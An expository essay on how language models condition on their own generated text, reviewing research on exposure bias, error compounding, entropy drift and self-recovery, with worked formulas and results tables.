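# When a language model's own outputs become the environment it acts in

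## How a language model comes to act on its own text

A language model is a program that takes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. To produce text, the software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. From the second token on, the model's input includes its own output. This hardly matters in a one-line answer. But in a long proof, a conversation that goes on for days, or an afternoon of work on a software project, much of the input can be text the model wrote itself, and a wrong guess or a good idea from near the start may still be part of the input at the end.

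Researchers have argued since at least 2015 about the consequences of a model acting on its own text. The systems they studied then were small neural networks that captioned images and translated single sentences. To follow the argument, readers need to know how these models generate text and how generation differs from training.

### One token at a time

A model's *context* is everything it reads when it produces its next token: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, results from tools, and *self-written text*, which is whatever the model has already written. A *prefix* is the text up to a given point, from which the model continues. Generation ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token, which *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) used so that outputs could vary in length.

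The model only ever supplies probabilities for the next token, but these fix the probability of a whole text through the product rule. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reply. Then

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

If a three-token reply has next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole reply has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. This product rule is exact for any probability distribution over sequences. Each factor depends on all the tokens before it.

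The most likely next token therefore may not begin the most likely text. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. After A, many continuations are plausible and the best has probability 0.5; after B, one continuation has probability 0.9. Always taking the most likely token leads to A and a text with probability 0.30, while the best text beginning with B has probability 0.36. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) states the general inequality and describes the usual remedy of the time, beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step and takes correspondingly more computation. The common alternative is to draw each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software takes the most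 likely token.

### Generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, typically describes a task as a series of steps. At each step, the system is in some state and takes an action, a transition rule determines the next state, and the system may receive a reward. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the task is a Markov decision process. The system's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

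Text generation fits this description closely. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token:

$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_{\le t}).$$

The end-of-sequence token leads to a final state. The reward is zero at every step but the last, when the finished reply receives a score. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) uses the same mapping for an older model, GPT-2. Its states are contexts, and each transition appends a token to the context.

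Writing a reply is an unusual decision process because each action has a certain result. When a language model chooses a token, the next state is always the old text plus that token, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. A robot that pushes a door, by contrast, has to find out whether the door opens.

A language model also has no action that deletes text it has already generated. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of generation, because the model itself cannot roll back an early error. This is a bit too strong, since a model that cannot remove an error can still add a correction. It can write a false sentence and then write that the sentence was false, and everything it generates afterward depends on both. How often models do this and how well it works are empirical questions.

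Between a model's replies, people and other programs add text to the context, such as a user's answer or a file or error message from a tool. *AgentRL* (2025) therefore splits the state into the context and the state of the outside environment, and treats a whole message as one action, whose probability is again the product of its tokens' probabilities. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model sees only part of the outside state, through the observations it receives. An observation that depends on what the model did, such as a test result or an error message, is called *external feedback*.

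### A short transcript

An invented example shows the two kinds of change together. A user asks a model that can run Python programs for the average of the March column in a spreadsheet file. The model reasons that it should load the file and average the column named "March", and writes a program to do so. The Python interpreter returns an error because the file has no column with that name. The error message lists the names in the file, which are "Jan", "Feb" and "Mar". The model works out what went wrong and sends a corrected program.

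| Part | Who wrote it | Tokens | Self-written share of the context so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and question | developer and user | 100 | 0% |
| Reasoning about the task | model | 120 | 55% |
| Tool call with the first program | model | 40 | 62% |
| Error message | Python interpreter | 60 | 50% |
| Reasoning about the error | model | 80 | 60% |
| Retry with the corrected program | model | 40 | 64% |

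When the model retries, its context contains both its wrong guess and the outside evidence against it. *CLEANER* (2026) uses the same layout for coding agents, with a repeating sequence of reasoning, code and observation. It marks each observation as a success or a runtime error.

The share in the last column depends heavily on how much the tools send back. If the error message had run to 2,000 tokens, the self-written share after the retry would be about 12%. For software work that is nearer to reality. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, measured the turns of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair code, and found that tool output made up around 84% of the tokens in an average turn. So it is wrong to picture every long agent run as a model talking mostly to itself. (The model does have an indirect hand in the other 84%, since a file appears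 in the context because the model asked for it.)

Reasoning can increase the share of a model's context that the model wrote itself. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, an openly available reasoning model, had to choose one direction of movement at a time. It wrote a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning, and at most 9,733, for each one-word decision.

The scaffold, the program that runs the model's tool calls and assembles its context, also affects how much of that context the model wrote. The simplest scaffolds feed the full history back at each step, which takes more computation as the history grows. *CoACT* (2026) gives this as the reason for compressing tool output before it enters the context. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared two ways to shorten old material. One replaces old tool output with a placeholder line and keeps all the model's reasoning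 and actions, which raises the self-written share. With a ten-token placeholder for the error message, the 64% in the last row becomes 72%. The other has a language model replace whole turns with a summary, so what remains of the old outside evidence is also model-written. "Append and continue" doesn't fully describe how these contexts change, so *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a general transition rule that may keep, summarise or drop parts of the history.

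A small difference in self-written text can precede a large difference in outcome. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues, with ten runs per task in each configuration. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. The temperature was zero, but rounding and the batching of requests on the hardware can produce differences even at that setting. The first 93 tokens were identical, and the runs diverged at token 94. One run went on to search for the relevant class, looked only in a single file whose path it had assumed, and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other went on to check the source code, searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

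This pair of runs illustrates how wording can matter. It can change the first tool call, which can change what the tool returns and everything the model reads next. Neither phrase was an error, so the pair isn't an example of one error causing another. The hardware noise that split the runs at token 94 also continued afterwards, so that token may not be the only cause of the failure.

### What training leaves out

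Training mostly starts from text that already exists. For each position in that text, the developer's software asks the model for its next-token probabilities and adjusts the model so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. With $w_1, \dots, w_T$ for the tokens of the training text, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

This is the product rule again, with a logarithm that turns the product into a sum. Every prefix in the sum comes from the data. Suppose the training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland", and the model gives most of its probability to "Sydney" after "is". The loss penalises that, but the next prediction still starts from "The capital of Australia is Canberra", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

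The method is called *teacher forcing*, and Arora and colleagues trace it to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It is like an exam in which the teacher marks part (a) and gives the student the right answer before part (b). *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls the result a comfort zone, because the next input is always the true token, however bad the model's prediction was.

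During generation, nothing replaces the model's tokens with those from the data, so if the model writes "Sydney", it continues from "Sydney". Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch *exposure bias*, because the model trains on prefixes from the data but generates from prefixes it wrote. In terms of the decision process, the policy learns from one distribution of states and then acts in another, which its own actions produce. The size of the mismatch depends on how good the model is, since the two distributions would be the same if the model reproduced the source of its training text perfectly.

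Exposure bias refers to a mismatch, and how much harm that mismatch does is a separate question. Arora and colleagues, who think the harm is real, describe an active debate in 2022 and cite He and colleagues (2019) among the doubters. Text from the web is full of false statements and of people correcting them, so a model trained only on such data has still been exposed to many errors, though not its own.

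### Base models, chat models, reasoning models and agents

How far exposure bias applies to a system depends on what its developers did after the first round of training. A *base model* has had only that first round, which is teacher forcing on a very large body of text. Zhang and colleagues call this training behaviour cloning, a term from robotics and control for copying an expert's recorded actions. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions.

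An *instruction-tuned model* has had further training on prompts paired with good responses. This step still uses teacher forcing, but on different data. Developers then often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the model generates a complete response, a scoring model built from human preferences rates it, and training makes highly rated responses more probable. Because the model generates the prefixes itself, this is *on-policy training*. Zhang and colleagues describe this stage as a decision problem with a single step, in which the prompt is the only state and the whole response is one action. This description is compatible with the token-by-token one but coarser, and it hides that the model takes its own earlier tokens as input while generating the response.

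A *reasoning model* has learned through reinforcement learning to write out its thinking before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. The answer then depends on a long stretch of text that the model itself wrote.

An *agent* is a model running in a loop in which it acts, receives an observation, and acts again. Bjarnason and colleagues define an agent as a model paired with a scaffold, so the same model can be a chatbot in one program and an agent in another. Developers can also train a model on whole runs of the loop, which can change the makeup of the text it writes. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks raised the share of an agent's output that was reasoning rather than tool calls from 0.22 to 0.39 with one scaffold and from 0.18 to 0.39 with another. According to the paper, this increase is not evidence of better reasoning.

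This kind of training has to track which tokens the model wrote. Cheng and colleagues describe a mask that assigns 1 to each token in a run that belongs to the agent's action and 0 to the rest, so that reward changes the probability of the model's own words but not of prompts or tool output. The training software uses this mask, but the model doesn't see it. When the model generates, it receives one long sequence and has to tell its own words from everyone else's by the markers between messages and by what the text says.

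The models of 2015 were trained only to continue text that people had written, whereas current reasoning models have also been trained extensively on continuing their own. The four views below differ partly over how much difference this training makes.

Bengio and colleagues, Ranzato and colleagues and, more recently, *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* hold that errors compound, because an early mistake leaves the model continuing text unlike its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that compounding is avoidable. Under certain conditions, they say, a model trained to imitate with the logarithmic loss above avoids the steep growth of error with length that earlier theory predicted. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, and Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024),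 in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, hold that models wrongly treat their own words as evidence, so a guess, once written down, counts as information about facts the model never observed. Others expect reward to teach a model to choose its words for their effect on what it writes later. This idea has roots in Ranzato and colleagues' treatment of the text generator as an agent rewarded for the finished sequence. Douglas and colleagues support it with a proof that repeatedly retraining a predictive model on its own actions moves it towards the best policy for its goal.

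## The case that errors compound

The mathematics behind this view comes from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that includes behaviour cloning. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell trained programs to play Mario Bros. and the racing game Super Tux Kart from images of the screen. An expert driver stays on the road, so recordings of good driving contain few images of the grass beside it. A program that copies the expert almost perfectly will still steer slightly wrong at some point. The next image then differs slightly from the recordings, the next command is less reliable, and the car may end up on the grass, where the program has few examples to copy.

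### From one slip to a quadratic bound

Suppose the task has $T$ steps and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. For a language model, the counterpart of $\epsilon$ is its error on prefixes from the training data.

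Now let the learner act alone. Until its first departure from the expert, it is in states that the expert would also have reached, so the error rates still hold, and the probability that the first departure comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that departure they tell us nothing. In the worst case the learner pays the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. The extra cost over the whole task is therefore at most

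$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound has two factors of $T$ because the learner has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the learner would make 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes didn't affect later steps, but the bound is 10. At 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is every step, so the theorem guarantees nothing for tasks of about $1/\epsilon$ steps or more.

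A worst case on paper may never occur in practice, but this one has concrete examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12 .$$

The formula gives the expected number of mistakes for a learner that must alternate between two symbols and chooses each one by looking at its last output. After one slip, every answer is wrong until a second slip corrects the sequence. With a slip probability of $\epsilon = 0.001$ per step, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000, compared with 0.1 and 1 if slips didn't affect later answers. The total grows almost quadratically at first, then at a steady rate once about half of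 new answers are wrong.

Ross and colleagues also work out when the damage stays small. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. Where an expert could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to length. Where one wrong turn ruins the rest, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the quadratic returns. (Foster and colleagues' conditions for avoiding steep growth, which belong to the next section, are of a different kind.)

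The theorem carries over to text, but $\epsilon$ needs a new definition before anyone can measure it for a language model. A steering command that differs from the expert's is plausibly a mistake, while two good writers will often choose different next words without either making an error. The results depend on which definition researchers choose.

### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a simpler argument in 2023, which *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on LeCun's keynote at MIT that July, records. LeCun (2024) put it on a slide for a talk at Harvard. All possible token sequences form a tree, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. If each token has probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

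$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n .$$

LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still arguing this in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Write $p = 1-e$ for the probability that one step goes right. Success after $t$ steps then has probability $p^t$, and setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ gives the longest task the model can do at that rate:

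$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Probability that a step goes right | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 105 | 693 | 2,301 |
| 0.9999 | 1,054 | 6,931 | 23,025 |

For small $e$, the length in the 50% column is roughly $0.69/e$, so halving the error rate only doubles that length. For half of all 10,000-token answers to be free of errors, $e$ would have to be about 7 in 100,000. That is a demanding rate, since reasoning models routinely write texts this long.

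People often present the two arguments together, but only the imitation theorem describes a slip changing what the learner sees next and so making further slips more likely. LeCun's formula gives every token the same chance of error. The probability of a fully correct output falls with length only because every token must be right and no error can be corrected later. Whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely depends on how its predictions change as its own text accumulates.

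### Entropy in long generations

Most of the token-level evidence concerns *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. It is zero when one token is certain, and its exponential is roughly the number of plausible choices. A model's entropy while it writes, averaged over many texts, should match its *log loss* on human text, which is the training loss $L$ averaged per token. If the entropy is higher, the model is less certain about its own text than its performance on human text warrants.

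In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested four models and found that each model's uncertainty started near the right level and climbed as the text it generated got longer. In the model with the smallest increase, the effective number of choices was 28.1 on human text and 34.7 on the model's own. For GPT-2, it rose from 23.7 to 61.2.

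They also proved a bound on how far this could go. Let $\varepsilon$ limit the average gap per token between the model and real language, in the standard measure called KL divergence, and let $M$ be the size of the vocabulary. After a small adjustment that rules out vanishingly small probabilities, the model's entropy per token and its log loss differ by at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\left(\ln M + \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right).$$

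The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much any bounded average can differ between two distributions, in proportion to the square root of their total divergence. Here the gaps at single tokens add up to a total divergence of about $T\varepsilon$ over the whole text. The limit is very loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a gap of 0.01, it is about 15 after 100 tokens, while a model that picked tokens entirely at random would have an entropy of only 10.8. Braverman and colleagues showed that the limit can't be improved in the worst case. Excellent one-step prediction is therefore compatible with almost any long-run behaviour, and whether a real model degrades has to be measured.

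Models larger than GPT-2 still largely have this problem in prose, as Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*.

Their explanation starts from a deliberately crude model of text. The learner sees $m$ tokens in training, and the $i$-th most common token has probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. When it generates, it behaves normally as long as every token in its context appeared at least twice in training. Once it emits a token that it saw only once, it derails, and from then on its entropy is higher by a constant $C$. If the chance of emitting such a token is $q$ per step, and $H_0$ is the normal entropy, the expected entropy at step $t$ is

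$$H_t = H_0 + C\left(1-(1-q)^t\right) \approx H_0 + q\,t\,C .$$

Over a text of $L$ tokens, the excess adds up to about $qCL^2/2$. The imitation theorem gives the same quadratic growth, because in both cases the learner cannot recover from an error.

More training data makes $q$ smaller, but how fast depends on the tail of rare tokens, because $q$ shrinks in proportion to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, the exponent is about −0.33, and a thousand times more data cuts derailments by a factor of ten. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero and more data barely reduces $q$, because new text brings in new rare tokens almost as fast as it makes the old ones familiar.

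Cao and colleagues then measured real models from four families, with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a human-written text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples per dataset. They fitted an exponent relating the gap between entropy and log loss to model size.

| Dataset | Measured $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
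|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Averaged over the families, the exponents are around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large has a gap about 11% smaller on prose and about 50% smaller on code. On human text, log loss stayed flat or fell slightly from the first token to the last, so document length alone doesn't explain the rise in entropy.

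The agreement with theory is encouraging, but it rests on only three datasets, two of which behave almost identically. Cao and colleagues ask for more. The formula also strictly applies only when $\alpha$ is above 1, which excludes Wikipedia. I trust the measurements more than the derailment explanation for them.

High entropy is associated with bad text. In samples from Qwen2.5-14B, medium-entropy passages read like an encyclopedia, while a high-entropy one drifted into nonsense about kiwi "tossed with autoimmune syrups". Very low-entropy passages were lists that repeated a pattern, or copies of the training data.

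Long outputs from current chat and reasoning models are nevertheless coherent, and Cao and colleagues suggest this is because lowering the temperature and instruction tuning both reduce entropy. In their tests, the largest tuned models even had too little entropy. (In the Llama 3 family, tuning seemed to make the mismatch worse, which they suspect is due to a fault in the tokenizer settings.) Reducing entropy in these ways raises log loss on human text, because the tuned model gives less probability to many things that people write. On this account, developers have suppressed the accumulation of error by giving up variety. Cao and colleagues also prove that a procedure could in principle remove the mismatch without raising log loss if it could predict how uncertain each possible continuation would become, but they describe it as impractical.

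### Repetition loops

Text can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming too predictable. Arora and colleagues gave GPT-2 the start of a Wikipedia passage about a naval blockade in the American Civil War. With greedy decoding (temperature zero), the model repeated "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" over and over.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how each repeated sentence makes another repeat more likely. Suppose one document in a thousand is of a repetitive kind, such as a chant or a log file, where the last sentence is repeated with probability 0.95. In all other documents, that probability is 0.01. At first, the probability of a repeat is about 1%. Each repeat makes it more likely that the document is the repetitive kind, so the probability of another rises to 9% after one repeat, 86% after two and 95% after three. These predictions are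 right for a text that somebody else is writing, but a predictor that supplies the repeats itself gets stuck repeating, because it uses its own repeats as evidence that the document is repetitive.

The decoding method matters because greedy decoding can choose a sentence that is improbable as a whole. If a sentence of 15 tokens has a probability of 1%, its tokens have an average probability of about 0.74, so each may well be the most likely at its position. Greedy decoding then enters the loop every time, whereas random sampling enters it about once in a hundred times. Arora and colleagues' figures fit this. On a scale from 0 to 1 for repeated four-token sequences, greedy decoding scored 0.90 and beam search 0.81. Sampling at temperature 1 scored 0.19, and human text 0.03.

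A repetition loop can start without an error, since the first copy of the repeated sentence may be good. It is still among the clearest cases of a model's own text making its next prediction worse.

### Counting the accumulated error

Arora and colleagues also tried to measure accumulation directly. They gave the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. They used another GPT-2, with extra training on Wikipedia, as a stand-in for a perfect writer. They measured the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in the generated text, added up these differences, and divided the total by the average difference per token on human text. For a text of $l$ tokens, the result should be $l$ if errors don't accumulate and $l^2$ in the quadratic worst case.

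The score grew faster than length, and Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic. It exceeded $l$ by 61% for greedy decoding, 70% for beam search, 39% for sampling at temperature 1 and 25% at temperature 1.2. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on human text, but only 0.40 with the accumulated error per token.

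This curve's shape supports the theory better than its height does. At 500 tokens, an excess of 61% means a score of about 805, compared with 500 if errors didn't accumulate at all and 250,000 in the worst case. So GPT-2's errors did accumulate, but at a tiny fraction of the rate the quadratic bound allows.

The measure of error accumulation may also be unreliable. It uses a close relative of the model under test as a stand-in for a perfect writer, and that relative's predictions may not be sensible once the text has become strange. It is also odd that more randomness lowered the measured accumulation, since Braverman and colleagues had found GPT-2's own text too random already. Nor does the score measure truth. The sample at temperature 1.2, which Arora and colleagues judge the most coherent, describes General Grant's arrest at a "Battle of Camp Amish".

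### The assumptions behind the argument

According to Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, LeCun's formula assumes that the error probability is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

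The argument depends less on errors being independent than on a steady error rate. Let $e_t$ be the probability of going wrong at token $t$ when everything before it is right. The probability that all $n$ tokens are right is then the product of the terms $1-e_t$, whether or not errors are independent. This probability declines exponentially only if $e_t$ stays above some fixed level. In a proof or a program, the early choices may be the hard ones, so $e_t$ may fall later. If $e_t$ is 0.01 for the first 100 tokens and 0.0001 after that, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 33% chance of being entirely correct, compared with 0.004% if $e_t$ is 0.01 throughout.

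LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, but if errors compound, one error makes others more likely. Suppose 1% of all tokens are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 37% of 100-token answers contain none. If the errors come in bursts of ten, each set off by a single error, the same number of errors falls into far fewer answers, and about 90% of answers contain none. For a given overall error rate, the more one error leads to others, the more LeCun's formula underestimates the share of flawless answers.

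The assumption that a model cannot recover from an error matters more, both in LeCun's formula and in the quadratic worst case. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a process that can return to the correct path. If such a process leaves the path with probability 0.01 per step and returns with probability 0.1, it is on the path about 91% of the time in the long run, however long the text. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* gives written reasoning as an example of where such returns happen. He et al. reported some self-recovery in language models as early as 2019. Miranda is interested in systems with a hard checker, such as the proof-checking language Lean, which can reject a bad step so that the model tries again.

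Finally, the argument holds only if a single error is fatal. That can be true of a false step in a proof, but not of a poorly chosen adjective in a story. If an answer that contains a mistake and then corrects it counts as correct in LeCun's tree, $e$ is the probability of an error that the model never repairs. That probability could be far lower than the rate at which the model makes errors, and a test of next-token accuracy on human text can't measure it.

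## The case that compounding is avoidable

To measure how much harm a model's own text does, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, trained small language models on Wikipedia and tested whether their continuations improved when human text replaced their own. If errors compound, a model should continue much worse after 100 tokens of its own writing than after 100 tokens of a real article.

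### Swapping the prefix

They first compared samples that the model generated from different prefixes. The prompt was the opening of an article about an air force officer named Frank Headlam. After 100 more tokens of the real article, the model wrote that Headlam "was captain of No. 4 Squadron". After 100 tokens of its own text, it wrote that he was chief flying instructor at "Moth City". Both continuations were fluent. Even after a string of random words ending in "Canterbury Oxford flagship looks person", the model wrote about a politician's death from "mild cancer of the left foot", which is nonsense but much closer to English than the random words were.

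To measure the effect, He and colleagues used two ratios, both equal to 1 if it makes no difference who wrote the prefix. One divides the quality or diversity of continuations after human prefixes by the same score after the model's own prefixes. The other compares next-word probabilities. With $P_M$ for the model, $P_D$ for the source of the data and $d$ for a distance between distributions, it is

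$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_M}\, d\big(P_M(\cdot\mid w),\,P_D(\cdot\mid w)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_D}\, d\big(P_M(\cdot\mid w),\,P_D(\cdot\mid w)\big)},$$

where $w$ is a prefix of a given length. Nobody knows the true next-word probabilities of human text, so for this ratio a 16-layer network played the part of the source, and a 4-layer network learned from its output. The small network's perplexity on real articles was 84, against 24 for the large one (lower is better), so there was plenty of error to amplify.

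| Prefix and measure | 20 tokens | 60 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text, quality (BLEU) | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Own text, diversity (backward BLEU) | 1.002 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| Own text, next-word distance | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| Shuffled human text, quality (BLEU) | 1.059 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| Shuffled human text, next-word distance | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

BLEU measures how much short word sequences overlap with real text. The model's own prefixes lowered its scores by at most 1 or 2%, and the loss mostly didn't grow with length. The diversity measure is an exception. Its loss rose from 0.2% to 1%, the direction that the compounding view predicts. The shuffled prefixes show that the ratios can detect a bad prefix.

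Human ratings gave a similar result. On a scale from 0 to 5, raters scored continuations of the model's own text 0.02 to 0.04 lower for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 lower for consistency with the prefix. Neither gap clearly increased as the prefix grew from 20 to 60 tokens.

In a further test, He and colleagues damaged a prefix, let the model write for a while, and scored only the text that came after that. The longer the model had been writing, the less the damage showed. They named this *self-recovery* and suggested that it counteracts exposure bias. The recovery is modest, because the quality score compares the continuation with Wikipedia text in general, so a fluent passage about the wrong person would count as a success. Random words are also easier to recognise as noise than a plausible false statement, and the experiment did not test whether a model corrects false statements.

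An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), gives a toy example of what strong exposure bias would require. Each text is two letters long, each letter is A or B, and the source produces all four combinations equally often. The model starts with A 90% of the time. Its prediction for the second letter is off by 0.4 after A and exactly right after B. The average error is then 0.2 on prefixes from the source and 0.36 on the model's own, a ratio of 1.8. So the model must favor the prefixes after which its predictions are worst. He and colleagues think teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model that predicts better after B has presumably seen more texts that begin with B, and should generate more of them.

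That is a good argument about a model that samples from its own probabilities. It is weaker for greedy decoding, with its repetition loops.

### Why the two measurements disagree

Arora and colleagues knew of this work and still concluded that errors accumulate. They objected that earlier tests relied on an informal definition of exposure bias. Yet their measure of excess error is similar to the second ratio above, since it divides the error per token on the model's text by the error per token on human text. With ordinary sampling they found 1.39, whereas He and colleagues found at most 1.03.

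Much of the difference may come from length. Arora and colleagues found that the excess grew almost linearly with length. If sampling followed that pattern, an excess of 39% at 512 tokens would be about 8% at 100 tokens, where the other experiment stopped. The choice of distance measure matters too. Arora and colleagues used KL divergence, which has no upper limit, so a few very bad predictions can dominate the average. The distances used in the other experiment have an upper limit.

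The reference models also differ. The 4-layer network was evaluated against the same source it had learned from, but GPT-2 was evaluated against a model with extra training on Wikipedia that GPT-2 lacked. Some of GPT-2's measured error therefore reflects a difference in style, and that part may have grown because the text moved further from its Wikipedia prompt.

So the two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest, at least over the first hundred tokens. Neither provides evidence about texts of several thousand tokens. A low ratio also doesn't show that a model writes well. He et al. point out that a model that ignores its context would pass their test. In an earlier version of their paper, a model trained by a method that avoids teacher forcing did better on its own prefixes than on human ones, although its developers acknowledge that it writes worse than ordinary models.

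### A problem of generalisation

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that teacher forcing is wrongly blamed. Maximizing the probability of the training texts requires true prefixes, because the product rule splits a text's probability into the probability of each token given the true tokens before it. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution this way, which would remove the mismatch between true prefixes and the model's own.

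On this view, a real model that does badly on its own text has failed to generalise to prefixes outside its training set. The usual test, the probability a model gives to held-out text, measures this failure poorly. If a model assigns probability to a sensible sentence that happens not to be in the test set, its score falls by as much as if it had assigned that probability to gibberish. People who complain of exposure bias are therefore applying some other standard, such as coherence, usually without stating it. Schmidt regards many proposed remedies, such as mixing the model's own words into training prefixes, as forms of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training set too closely.

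This doesn't make the errors rarer, but it widens the choice of remedies, because anything that improves predictions after unfamiliar prefixes should help, including more data. It also suggests treating teacher forcing as a way to fit whole texts, as He and colleagues do in the earlier version of their paper. They rewrite the training loss as the KL divergence between the data and the distribution from which the model samples. Training on human prefixes therefore pushes the model's own output towards the data. How strongly it does so, and how that depends on length, is a theoretical question.

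### Log loss and whole sequences

Foster and colleagues answer it for imitation in general. An expert provides $n$ complete demonstrations of $T$ steps each. The learner chooses the policy with the lowest log loss from a set $\Pi$ of candidates. We assume for now that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy (*realisability*).

The log loss summed over one demonstration is the negative logarithm of the probability of all the expert's choices together. Minimising it is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation for whole sequences, and standard results limit the error at that level. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

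$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big)\;\le\;\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the learner. The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_y(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)})^2$ over all sequences $y$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. The length $T$ doesn't appear in the formula.

If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, and the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most $4R$ times this distance. That gives

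$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

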